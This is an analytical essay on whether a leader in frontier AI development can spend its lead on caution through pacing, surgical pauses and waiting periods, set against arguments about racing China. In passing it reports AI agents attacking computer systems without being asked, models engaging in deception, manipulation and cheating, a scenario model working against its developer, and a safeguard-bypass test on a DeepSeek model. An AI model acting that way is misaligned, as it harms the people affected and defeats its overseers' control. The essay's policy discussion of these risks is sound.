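# Whether a technological lead can be spent on caution

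## What a lead is and what slowing down costs it

A technological lead is how far the front-runner in developing a technology is ahead of a rival. People usually measure it by the months or years the rival would need to reach the front-runner's current level. A leader whose closest rival is a year behind could work more slowly for a while, test what it has built, put off irreversible choices, and still be ahead at the end. Giving up part of the lead for more time in this way is called spending or burning it.

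The question came up early in the nuclear age. In the autumn of 1949 the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb, and in January 1950 President Truman ordered the work to go on. In 2026 the argument is mostly about artificial intelligence, where a few American companies lead and compete with one another and with Chinese developers. Dario Amodei, who runs one of those companies, Anthropic, gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI models had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models become critically powerful would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously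 wrong, if developers used it for safety work. A lead is one possible source of that time.

### Some terms from AI development

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the term by capability alone, with no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing used to train it, so the boundary moves as the technology improves. Compute means the chips and computing time that developers use to train and run models. Every company has a limited amount to divide between research and paying customers, which is why many proposals for slowing down are about compute.

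Training produces a large file of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies that file has the model. A rival without the file can still gain some of the model's ability through distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Safety work includes testing, security, and alignment. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Safety work competes for people and chips with capabilities research, which makes models more capable.

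Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build better AI models, which in turn build better ones. Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) quotes and answers a passage in which Amodei points out that it comes in degrees. At the mild end, companies have for years let models write data-filtering code. At the far end, a model would design its successor with no human taking part or understanding the result. Amodei says that AI cannot yet do this but may be able to soon, and that any company that tried it would be acting dangerously.

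### Leads between companies and leads between countries

A lead can be between companies or between countries, and a country's lead is the distance between its best developer and the other country's best developer. Amodei estimated both in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wrote that the US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to twelve months, in a paragraph that StanislavKrym (2026) reposted on LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. These figures are rough, because Amodei runs one of the companies and has to estimate what the others have not released. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Lifland belongs, puts the leading country's lead at four to eight months.

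A company can decide alone to use its lead over a domestic rival, but using their longer lead over foreign developers requires holding back both companies. Suppose company A is two months ahead of company B in the same country and nine months ahead of the best foreign developer. If A stops alone, B catches up in two months. If both stop, the foreign developer needs seven months to catch up with B and nine to catch up with A. Amodei's September plan includes a step for this, in which frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. He concedes that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.

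*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts strategies by how much time different actors could make available. A single leading company has a lead of two to nine months, the US government might secure one to three years, and strong international cooperation might give ten years. These are planning assumptions, not measurements, but they show how much the available time depends on who is slowing down.

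### The arithmetic of stopping and slowing

In the simplest case, the rival advances steadily at the leader's normal pace and gets nothing from the leader. If the leader stops completely, its lead shrinks by one month every month, so a lead of L months allows a full stop of L months.

If the leader slows down instead, let s be the fraction of normal speed at which it goes on working. Each month the rival makes a month's progress and the leader makes s of a month's progress, so the lead shrinks by 1 − s. It lasts

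L / (1 − s) months.

If the leader has a six-month lead and slows to half speed, the rival draws level in 6 / 0.5 = 12 months. The table gives this time for some other cases.

| Leader's speed | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| A quarter of normal | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Half of normal | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Three quarters of normal | 12 | 24 | 48 |

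A lead of L months allows L months of delay at any speed, despite how generous the bottom row looks. After twelve months at half speed, the leader has made six months of progress, so it is six months behind its own schedule, just as it would be after a six-month stop. But at half speed, the safety researchers get twelve months to work instead of six, and the models they study improve during that time.

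Amodei believes that good safety work needs capable models to work on. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about how a dangerous one might behave, and he compares studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. The same concern affects when a leader should use its lead. *How to think about slowing AI* objects even to a joint slowdown by all the leading companies if it comes early, because it uses up their lead and leaves them less able to slow down in the last stretch before dangerous systems arrive. On this view, a month of lead is most useful late, and a leader that uses it early does not get it back.

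All the figures in the table give the time until the rival catches up. A leader that wants to keep R months of its lead can slow down for only (L − R) / (1 − s) months. For example, a leader that is six months ahead and wants to stay two months ahead can run at half speed for eight months instead of twelve.

The two sides may also differ in their normal speed. Suppose the leader's full speed is v times its rival's. If the leader slows to a fraction s of its full speed, a lead of L months lasts L / (1 − sv) months, and if sv is 1 or more, the lead does not shrink. A leader that is normally 1.5 times as fast as its rival still moves at three quarters of the rival's pace when it drops to half speed, so a six-month lead lasts 24 months. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Avi Parrack, 2026) suggests that the United States may be in roughly this position. In what he calls a preliminary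 analysis, Parrack estimates that a leading US company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research roughly 1.9 times as fast when both have equally capable models. If that is right, the company could run at a little over half speed without losing ground.

The letter s stands for the speed of the leader's overall progress, so a company that postpones one training run while its researchers continue their experiments has slowed much less than the postponement suggests. A six-month lead also means a larger difference in what two models can do when progress speeds up, as Amodei says it has since about the summer of 2026.

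The formula also fails for a rival that relies partly on copying the leader, because such a rival slows down when there is nothing new to copy and so needs more months to catch up than it is behind. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a rival six months behind needs twelve months to catch up with a leader that has halted. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* likewise allows about a year for a rival to close a lead of four to eight months.

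### What caution covers

The case for caution starts from the fact that safety work takes time. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that, at each stage of development, people need enough time to make sure that the next stage's AI systems will not destroy them. AI systems that do most of the alignment research would help, but even they would need time. Developers can get this time in several ways, some of which use up more of their lead than others.

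The most direct way to spend a lead on caution is to slow development. Amodei calls this pacing, and says it means that companies take long enough to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders confirm they have done so, without halting training or technical progress. Parrack's definition is close to the arithmetic above: running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example under a cap on research compute, while the company continues to sell its existing models. A pause goes further. Geoffrey Irving's *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) describes one in which a company stops either all its frontier training runs or those runs together with its small-scale capabilities research. Staff move to alignment and products, and training resumes if the pause does not lead others to pause, so the leader loses only the months it takes to find out.

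A second group of measures puts tests and waiting between one step and the next. For example, a waiting period bars a company from using a new model for capabilities research for a set time after training. Amodei proposes that the law initially set this period at perhaps 60 to 90 days. The leader still has the better model during that time but can't use it to help build the next one.

A company that delays the public release of a finished model loses sales, and perhaps customers, but its researchers can keep working, so its lead in capability may not shrink. The same is true of what *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* calls a safety floor, which moves compute from customers to safety research without taking any from capabilities research. Both measures reduce revenue, but they shorten the lead only if the company would have spent that revenue on research.

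Caution can also mean delaying irreversible decisions. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies. Handing AI research over to AI systems may be just as hard to reverse. Delay helps even if researchers learn nothing new, because governments and the public can use the time to decide whether they want these steps taken.

### Three positions

The first position is that a leader can and should give up part of its lead for safety. Parrack argues this for the United States because its real advantage is a lead of several years in compute, and Amodei also thinks the country is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The essayist Scott Alexander's Plan C applies the idea to companies. Those that take alignment seriously would widen their lead, pause together when AI is about to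 become truly dangerous, and release a safe model just before the others catch up. Alexander would prefer a global pause but doubts that it will happen, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*.

The second position is that a leader should not slow down, because its rivals will use the time to overtake it. Elliot Leavy (2026) takes this position in the headline *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) applies it to companies in *Three Points About AI Safety*, arguing that if the leading ones paused now, the trailing ones would catch up and companies would take more risks. Decker does want leaders to spend on safety, but he thinks they can do so only if they keep their lead, which puts him close to Alexander.

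The third position is that no lead is long enough to make the technology safe, and that trying to get one makes everybody go faster. Lifland argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, so the time has to come from an international agreement. His colleagues told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that they would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, adds that Plan C is in practice the same as racing, since under both, those who believe they are the good side should accelerate now.

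Several questions divide these positions, most of them factual. They include how far ahead leaders are, whether a leader can know the size of its own lead, and whether leads last. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that giving up safety for speed makes sense only if the advantage endures. A lead that thieves or imitators can wipe out is no use to a cautious leader either. The third position depends on whether a leader's visible success makes its rivals hurry, and on how much a few months can improve safety compared with ten years. Plan C also needs a leader that will slow down when the time comes, with competitors close behind and money at stake. If leaders will not do that, the remaining question is whether rivals can agree to slow down together, or even to help whichever of them is ahead.

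## The case for spending a lead on caution

Writers who want a leader to spend its lead usually argue for one or two steps and take the rest for granted. The whole argument has six premises:

1. One actor is ahead of its rivals.
2. It knows roughly how far ahead it is.
3. Its lead lasts while it slows down.
4. It is willing to slow down.
5. It can turn the extra time into safety.
6. Slowing down late, shortly before the technology becomes dangerous, achieves more than slowing down early.

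If all six hold, the leader should protect its lead until the dangerous stage is near and then use most of it for testing and safety research. It still reaches that stage first, with a safer system than it would have built at full speed.

All six premises are empirical, but some are easier to check than others. Analysts can already estimate who is ahead and by how much. They can't observe whether a lead survives a long slowdown, or whether a leader under pressure will slow down at all, until a leader is in that position. Whether extra time improves safety depends on how alignment research works, particularly on whether researchers learn more from stronger models.

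The conclusion also rests on the value judgements that lower risk is worth the wait for the technology's benefits and that it would be worse if the rival got the technology first. Without the second judgement, the leader would have no reason to speed up again when its lead ran out, and could go on working slowly until the system was safe.

### The surgical pause

In 2023 thousands of AI scientists and others signed an open letter asking companies to pause work on the most powerful models for six months. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) reviews the debate that followed. All the debaters thought AI was dangerous, yet the debate's organizers could find nobody to argue for the six-month pause. Most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway. Chips would also keep improving during the pause, and this stored-up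 potential, called a compute overhang, would let models make one large jump when training resumed instead of many small steps that researchers could study. The developers most worried about safety were also the most likely to comply, so they would lose ground to the others.

The surgical pause is meant to avoid these problems by choosing the date and the length more carefully. Alignment researchers do better work when they have more advanced models to experiment on, so the pause should come right before someone builds dangerous AI. Its length depends on how far behind the rival is. Alexander supposes that the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years away, and concludes that the right pause seems to be 1.9999 years. Taken literally, that would leave the West less than an hour ahead. The reasoning is that safety researchers could have used any lead left over at the end.

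Alexander admits that the leader might not know when it is on the verge of dangerous AI or how big its lead is. Supporters of the surgical pause therefore advise being very conservative about both.

Planning around the low end of the estimated lead can make the pause much shorter. Suppose the leader's best estimate of its lead is 24 months, but the true figure could be as low as 15. To be sure of finishing three months ahead, it can plan on a pause of only 12 months, rather than the 21 its best estimate would allow. The leader may also misjudge when its models will become dangerous. Pausing too early uses up lead while the models are still too weak for researchers to learn much from them, but pausing too late is worse because the leader has already built the dangerous system. A careful leader would therefore start the pause earlier than seems necessary and end it earlier than its best estimate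 allows.

The plan's main attraction is that a single leading company could carry it out without a treaty, a law or an agreement with its competitors, although any of these would provide more time. Alexander was willing to consider a strong pause if other countries cooperated, and otherwise a weaker one that did not put the United States behind hostile countries.

Choosing a later date does not remove the compute overhang. Chips also improve during a surgical pause, and a pause of nearly two years leaves more time for this than one of six months. Alexander quotes a correspondent who describes a possible scenario in which the United States notices that China is catching up, ends the pause early, and uses all the accumulated computing power at once.

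A harder problem is that the pause ends when the rival gets close, whether or not the researchers have finished. If they still don't know how to control the system after 23 months, the plan is to build it anyway. That makes sense only if the leader's half-understood system would be less dangerous than the rival's. If both would be catastrophic, building it first achieves nothing, and the pause should last as long as it takes to make the system safe.

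### How much lead is enough

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom assesses the front-runner's position mainly by comparing its lead over the next project with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, a lead of a few months could give one project what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world. If it lasts years, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

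Bostrom also thought that the closer a race is, the more competitors favour speed over safety, which supports the idea that a comfortable lead leaves room for care. But the same lead could also give a project power over everyone else. He favoured collaboration between projects, partly to reduce haste and partly to share the benefits more widely.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States needs a "healthy lead" over China because safety would be extremely hard to manage in a close race. He wrote that a two-year lead would let the country give up some months for extra alignment work during the most dangerous period, while a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety. He also thought the lead would need protecting. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), quoted his warning that key breakthroughs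 would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months unless security improved.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Alexander, Lifland and others, has an ending in which a fictional American company slows down with a lead of only about two months. The company finds signs that its best model is working against it, so it restricts the model, brings in outside researchers, confirms the problem and shuts the model down. It then builds successors whose reasoning people can follow. Meanwhile, the US government gives the company the compute of its American competitors, so it also becomes faster and does not rely on the two months alone. The scenario's writers said that they did not endorse many of the steps in this ending and that it made optimistic assumptions about alignment.

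### Anthropic's argument for a lead over China

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) compares two possible states of the competition between the United States and China in that year. Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead when the paper was published, and thought that policy could turn this into the lasting lead of 12 to 24 months that it wanted. With that lead, Chinese developers would not match a major American advance made in 2028 until 2029 or 2030.

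Anthropic gives several reasons for wanting a large lead. It thinks the political systems in which people build the most capable AI will shape the norms for its use, and it does not want an authoritarian government to set those norms. It also sees a military advantage, because whoever first has a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own can use it against others before they have a defence. Its example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected partners in April 2026. Finally, it expects a large lead to make talks with China about AI safety more productive.

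Anthropic argues that if Chinese models were level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries would feel more pressure to release products quickly without careful testing. Governments might also hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. In Anthropic's better scenario, the long lead gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules for frontier AI.

Anthropic supports its preference for an American lead with figures on safety practice. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. When US government testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. These figures are good evidence that Chinese models were easier to misuse. They are weaker evidence about which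 country is more likely to lose control of an AI system, and the agents that attacked outside computer systems in the summer of 2026 belonged to an American company.

The argument about neck-and-neck competition is also weak because it concerns only China. Anthropic's closest competitors are American, so a two-year lead over Chinese developers gives American companies room to be cautious only if they slow down together or their government makes them.

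The value of a lead also depends on what it is in. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) notes that one country might have the best model while the other uses AI in more factories, schools and vehicles. He thinks a lead matters only when it changes what one side can do to the other, and that an overwhelming American lead might prompt China to act before the advantage became permanent. Anthropic also distinguishes how capable models are from how widely a country uses them, though it considers capability more important.

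The distinction between AI research and AI use helps the case for slowing down, because research can slow while use continues. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times China's AI compute. If China put half of its compute into research and one American company matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute as China left for running AI. Even if the two countries' models became equally good, the United States could run many more of them. Parrack also doubts that working at full speed produces the fastest progress. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back weeks to months in 2026, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of that delay.

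### Why slow down in 2026 and not in 2023

Anthropic's May paper proposed tighter export controls on chips, action against distillation, and more exports of American AI, but it did not propose that anyone slow down. Four months later, Amodei proposed slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he tried to show that the extra time had become useful.

Amodei judges any slowdown by what people would do with the time. In 2023, he says, there was no good answer, because models could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception, manipulation, cheating or cyberattacks. By 2026 models did all these things, which made them dangerous but also worth studying. He now calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong, which is why he expects so much from an extra year or two.

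A handful of alignment researchers told Alexander that they still had plenty of work to do on GPT-4, the strongest model available in 2023. Researchers can be busy with a weak model and still learn more from a strong one. But if the work on GPT-4 was useful, a slowdown in 2023 would have had some value, and the case for waiting would be that a later slowdown is worth more.

Waiting to use a lead is also risky. A month of lead saved in 2023 was still available in 2026 only if nobody had stolen or copied the technology in the meantime. Some safety work also takes a long time whatever models exist. Parrack notes that the leading companies are not on track to protect themselves against state spies. Some people also worry that if the pause comes very late, AI systems will already be persuasive enough to mislead the people who are supposed to use the time to think.

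Amodei in effect says in his essay that the late stage has arrived. He fears that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the whole internet through a persistent network of hijacked computers. He argues that an American slowdown should still be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes, as quoted in Shultz (2026), *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. If they slow down more than that, he expects Chinese projects to pull ahead, run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and become able to dominate democracies militarily. Shultz replies that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about alignment, and that American companies are not preventing the risks carefully either.

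The American lead may be too short. In September Amodei asked for a year or two, but in May Anthropic estimated only that American models were at least several months ahead. A lead of less than a year would not cover even the low end of what he wants. He also writes that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead, which can be true only if something else widens the lead while the companies slow down. His proposals include keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stopping unauthorized distillation and improving security at AI companies, all of which would slow China. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hoped for in May would cover the time he asked for.

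People also disagree about whether a year or two would be enough. Lifland does not think people are that close to knowing, with high confidence, how to align AI that far exceeds human ability, even if AI systems help with the research. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. No one has measured how much a year of alignment research lowers the risk. Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because a year could substantially reduce a large risk and still leave an unacceptable one.

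Lifland also rejects the late timing. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. But if the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he too would spend a lead on caution, by having the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

### Whether a leader would ever spend it

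An actor that is ahead could slow down for a while without being overtaken, but there are reasons to think it might never do so, even if it justified its lead as a way to make time for caution.

The main objection is that the reasons for getting a lead remain once the leader has it. If it would be a disaster for China to lead in 2026, it would still be one in 2028, when the models are more powerful. In the better scenario in Anthropic's paper, set in 2028 after transformative AI has arrived, the American lead is 12 to 24 months "and the lead is growing," which means nobody is spending it. Anthropic also wants the lead for cyber defence, for deterring China and for bargaining with it, and a longer lead is more useful for all three. The breathing room it describes comes from staying ahead, and the paper does not say when the companies would use it to go more slowly.

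The surgical pause leaves the decision to pause with the leader, who has the most reason to put it off. Nobody knows exactly where the danger point is, so at every stage the leader can use the argument for pausing late to justify continuing, by saying that the models are not yet dangerous enough and that stronger ones would teach researchers more.

Financial incentives push in the same direction. Karpf observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. He adds in his newsletter piece *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. The point holds even if Amodei is sincere, because a sincere leader still faces the same investors and competitors.

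Anthropic has said that a pause by one developer alone would change the front-runner without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. This worry is reasonable when the closest rival is a few months behind, but it also gives every leading company a reason to wait for the others. Anthropic took on only one of the three steps in the September essay alone, which was to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. That access makes a slowdown easier to verify, but it does not slow anything down and uses almost none of the lead.

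Anthropic's later conduct gives both sides some evidence. Amodei wrote in November that the company had at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. It also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from the dangerous stage, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

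ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. The company may still have held back somewhat, because AI now speeds up the research itself, and a company can move faster than last year while staying below the speed it could reach. A leader can therefore practise some restraint and still approach the dangerous stage faster than before.

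A lead that is never spent on caution is worse than wasted effort. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field," although he believes that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices more strongly. If he is right about both, the field speeds up while the leader is building its lead, but most of the caution comes only if the leader later chooses to slow down.

Defenders of the argument could answer that someone other than the leader can make that choice. A law limiting the speed of research would slow even an unwilling company, and Amodei asks for such a law. Karpf objects to the voluntary version, arguing that bank supervisors, Amodei's model for evaluators inside AI companies, are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties on banks.

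## The case that a leader cannot afford to slow down

Opponents of slowing down give four reasons why even a willing leader might be wrong to do it. The lead may be too small to risk. A less careful developer may take the leader's place. Chips and ideas may pile up during a pause and cause a sudden jump in ability when it ends. And every month of delay postpones the technology's benefits, including new medicines. The last two objections would apply even if a treaty made the whole world pause together.

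### A lead too small to risk

Members of the Trump administration have made this argument about China, and the law professors Arbel and Tokson quote two of them in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (2026). Vice President JD Vance feared that if the United States paused to work on safety, Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, ordering the armed forces to build AI into a variety of systems, said that speed wins and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment."

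Critics of Amodei's September 2026 essay used the same reasoning against him. President Trump posted that whoever wins AI, wins, and Leavy agreed, calling a slowdown "painful self-sabotage." He thinks a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by producing the open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify) that everyone else builds on. He thinks Amodei's plan threatens both, because nobody can inspect or recall an open-weight model once it is public. He adds that China already leads in such models, and that the Chinese model Qwen had three billion downloads in six months.

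These reactions rest on a comparison of two mistakes. If the United States goes too fast, it may have accidents, but it can repair the damage and still has the better technology. If it goes too slowly and China overtakes it, it may never get the lead back. Nobody knows exactly how large the lead is, so even a short slowdown could use up more of it than planned.

The comparison leaves out irreparable accidents, such as losing control of a very capable AI system. Hegseth's ranking of the risks is reasonable for a system that sometimes misbehaves, but finishing first does not help a country that cannot control what it has built. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks why anyone should assume the country would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other national strength.

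Parrack thinks that America's compute makes up for a research lead of only a few months, but that this could fail if China pools its compute while American companies keep theirs separate, or if export controls on chips break down. *America First*, an online essay published after the Chinese company Moonshot released a model in 2026, gives another reason a thin lead might survive a slowdown. If Chinese open models owe much of their progress to American work, a joint slowdown by American companies would slow them too. *America First* calls this speculation.

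China gave the critics some support by dismissing the plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). But the plan included keeping chips from China, so this response is poor evidence of how China would treat an offer without that condition.

### What safety rules would cost

Politicians use the same argument against measures much milder than a slowdown. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style regulation. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander tried to estimate how much of the lead such rules would use up.

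Alexander starts from an American advantage of about ten to one in compute, which he thinks is worth one to two years. He then estimates the cost of complying with the main safety bills of 2025, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results. He puts the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run such tests, at $5 million and $15 million. He assumes a company would spend $25 million on the same work, which is a thousandth or less of the $25 billion to $75 billion needed to train a model like GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that staff time and delay would bring the total to about 1 percent, and he adds another 1 percent for the next round of demands, such as outside audits. The advantage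 in model size then falls from 10 times to about 9.8 times.

His figures also give a cost in time. If a tenfold advantage is worth 12 to 24 months, and equal ratios of compute are worth equal amounts of time, then a 2 percent increase in cost uses up

log(1.02) / log(10) ≈ 0.0086

of the lead, or three to six days. Alexander allows that he could be wrong by a factor of ten, and that there could be ten such burdens. Ten rules that each added 10 percent would multiply the cost by about 2.6 and use up five to ten months, which could decide a close race.

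Alexander argues that chip exports affect the American lead far more than safety regulation does. He cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that without smuggling the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026. Smuggling at the usual rate would cut this to 10 times, and permitting sales of advanced chips would cut it to about 2. Alexander therefore finds it odd that David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed safety regulation while trying to loosen export controls. Amodei made the same comparison when he said that the real risk to American leadership was filling China's data centers with American chips, not a single state law that applies only to the largest companies.

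Alexander is not sure that safety rules slow the United States down relative to China. SB 53 makes large developers report how they protect their model weights, which also helps keep out Chinese spies. Tags that let governments locate chips would make smuggling harder. Modest rules now might prevent an accident that would frighten governments into imposing much harsher ones.

The estimate is convincing for rules about testing and disclosure, but it does not cover a deliberate slowdown. A year at half speed uses up six months of lead, 30 to 60 times as much as he estimated for those rules.

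### Whether there is a race to lose

Arbel and Tokson object to describing military competition in AI as a race. The race to the Moon had a finish line, but this competition is a continuing accumulation of dangerous abilities. A country that gets ahead keeps its advantage only until its rivals acquire the same weapons. It could make the advantage permanent only by using it to conquer or disable them. Arbel and Tokson write that policymakers who want to do that should tell the public.

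They think the economic prize is also smaller than it looks. AI products have few network effects. Unlike a telephone service, they don't become much more useful to each customer as others join, so users can switch models easily. Usage figures in the Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* support this. The most popular model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025, and four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter in April 2026 were Chinese.

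Describing AI development as a race may also help to cause one. Each country sees the other's investment as aggressive and invests more in response, and companies get an excuse to skimp on safety. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how company leaders promoted this view. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win the AI war. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing may not be in the racers' interest, because it raises the risk of catastrophe and the winner may not be able to dominate the losers.

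Arbel and Tokson consider the United States' lead useful at the margin and do not want the country to give it up. They want officials to weigh its benefits against its drawbacks, as they do with medicines and cars. Their argument is weakest on recursive self-improvement, which could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this, but nobody has yet seen the process run far enough to know. Their argument is also awkward for supporters of a cautious leader, because if leads are short and bring little power, the United States loses little by slowing down but has little time to spend on caution.

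### A less careful developer takes over

Sacks answered Amodei's essay by asking why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down, as Bolt reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). The usual reply is that a company that slows down alone loses its place to a competitor that cares less about safety. Anthropic gave this reason in June 2026, when it called for a joint pause. Five days later it released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out.

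Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful developer has an 80 percent chance of building a very powerful AI system safely, and the company that would replace it has a 60 percent chance. If the careful developer stops and nobody else does, the risk of disaster doubles from 20 to 40 percent.

This is an argument against stopping for good, and it is much weaker against slowing down. Suppose that going more slowly raises the careful developer's chance of success to 90 percent, but that with probability q the other company overtakes it. The overall chance of a safe outcome is then

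0.9 × (1 − q) + 0.6 × q = 0.9 − 0.3q.

This is better than 80 percent whenever q is below one third. A leader with a comfortable lead can keep q well below that by speeding up again before its rival arrives, which is the idea behind the surgical pause.

Stopping alone can also be worthwhile if it persuades others to stop. If everybody pausing would raise the chance of success to 95 percent, the careful developer should pause when it thinks the others are more than about 57 percent likely to follow. It needs much less confidence to try a short pause of the kind Irving describes, because it can resume if nobody joins.

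The example also assumes that only the first system matters. If the careful developer goes ahead and the careless one builds its own system a few months later, both have to turn out safe. When the two risks are independent, the chance of that is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 percent, which is lower than the 60 percent chance if the careful developer stays out. For the replacement argument to work, the first system must prevent or contain the damage from the second. Amodei believes that it can, because he expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. He may be right about cyberattacks, where the same model can find flaws and help to fix them, but it is less clear that he is right about an AI system that its makers cannot control.

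The developers also supply the numbers themselves, so every company can believe that it is the 80 percent company and its competitors are the 60 percent ones, and they all continue. Some companies' safety policies let them loosen their rules if rivals do not adopt similar ones.

Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) extends the argument from companies to countries. Belrose, an AI researcher, expects that if some Western countries paused, the researchers who care least about safety would work for laboratories elsewhere, often remotely. Governments outside the pause would invest more to get ahead while they could, and illegal laboratories would rent computers abroad.

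Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, questions how hard it would be for the companies to agree. In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), she notes that four of the people apparently unable to resist the race themselves say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk. Events in September 2026 partly supported her. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that by the evening of the day Amodei published his essay, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips, had dissented two days earlier. A company gives up very little by agreeing in public, but it then has a harder time claiming that the others would never slow down.

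Amodei used to stress that stopping was impossible. In an August 2025 podcast interview with John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, he said that he did not advocate stopping or pausing the technology and that it was "just not possible." He said that adversaries would carry on and that even the slightest restraint faced opposition backed by trillions of dollars of capital. In November 2026 he wrote that stopping or pausing was still "both infeasible and undesirable," but that developers had to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous stretch safely.

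So he has changed his mind about speed but not about stopping. His two reasons for the change, faster progress and the attack by OpenAI's agents, both concern the danger. Neither makes a rival less likely to overtake a company that slows down alone, so his plan relies on other companies and governments joining in.

### Progress stored up during a pause

Belrose also argues that the compute overhang would make the eventual danger worse. She assumes that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every 2.5 years during a pause, as it did from 2006 to 2021. A dollar would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, AI might advance too quickly for people to notice and correct its faults. She thinks almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps like this.

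Governments could lift a pause gradually, but she doubts that they would. Countries outside the pause would be catching up, and political pressure to end it quickly would grow.

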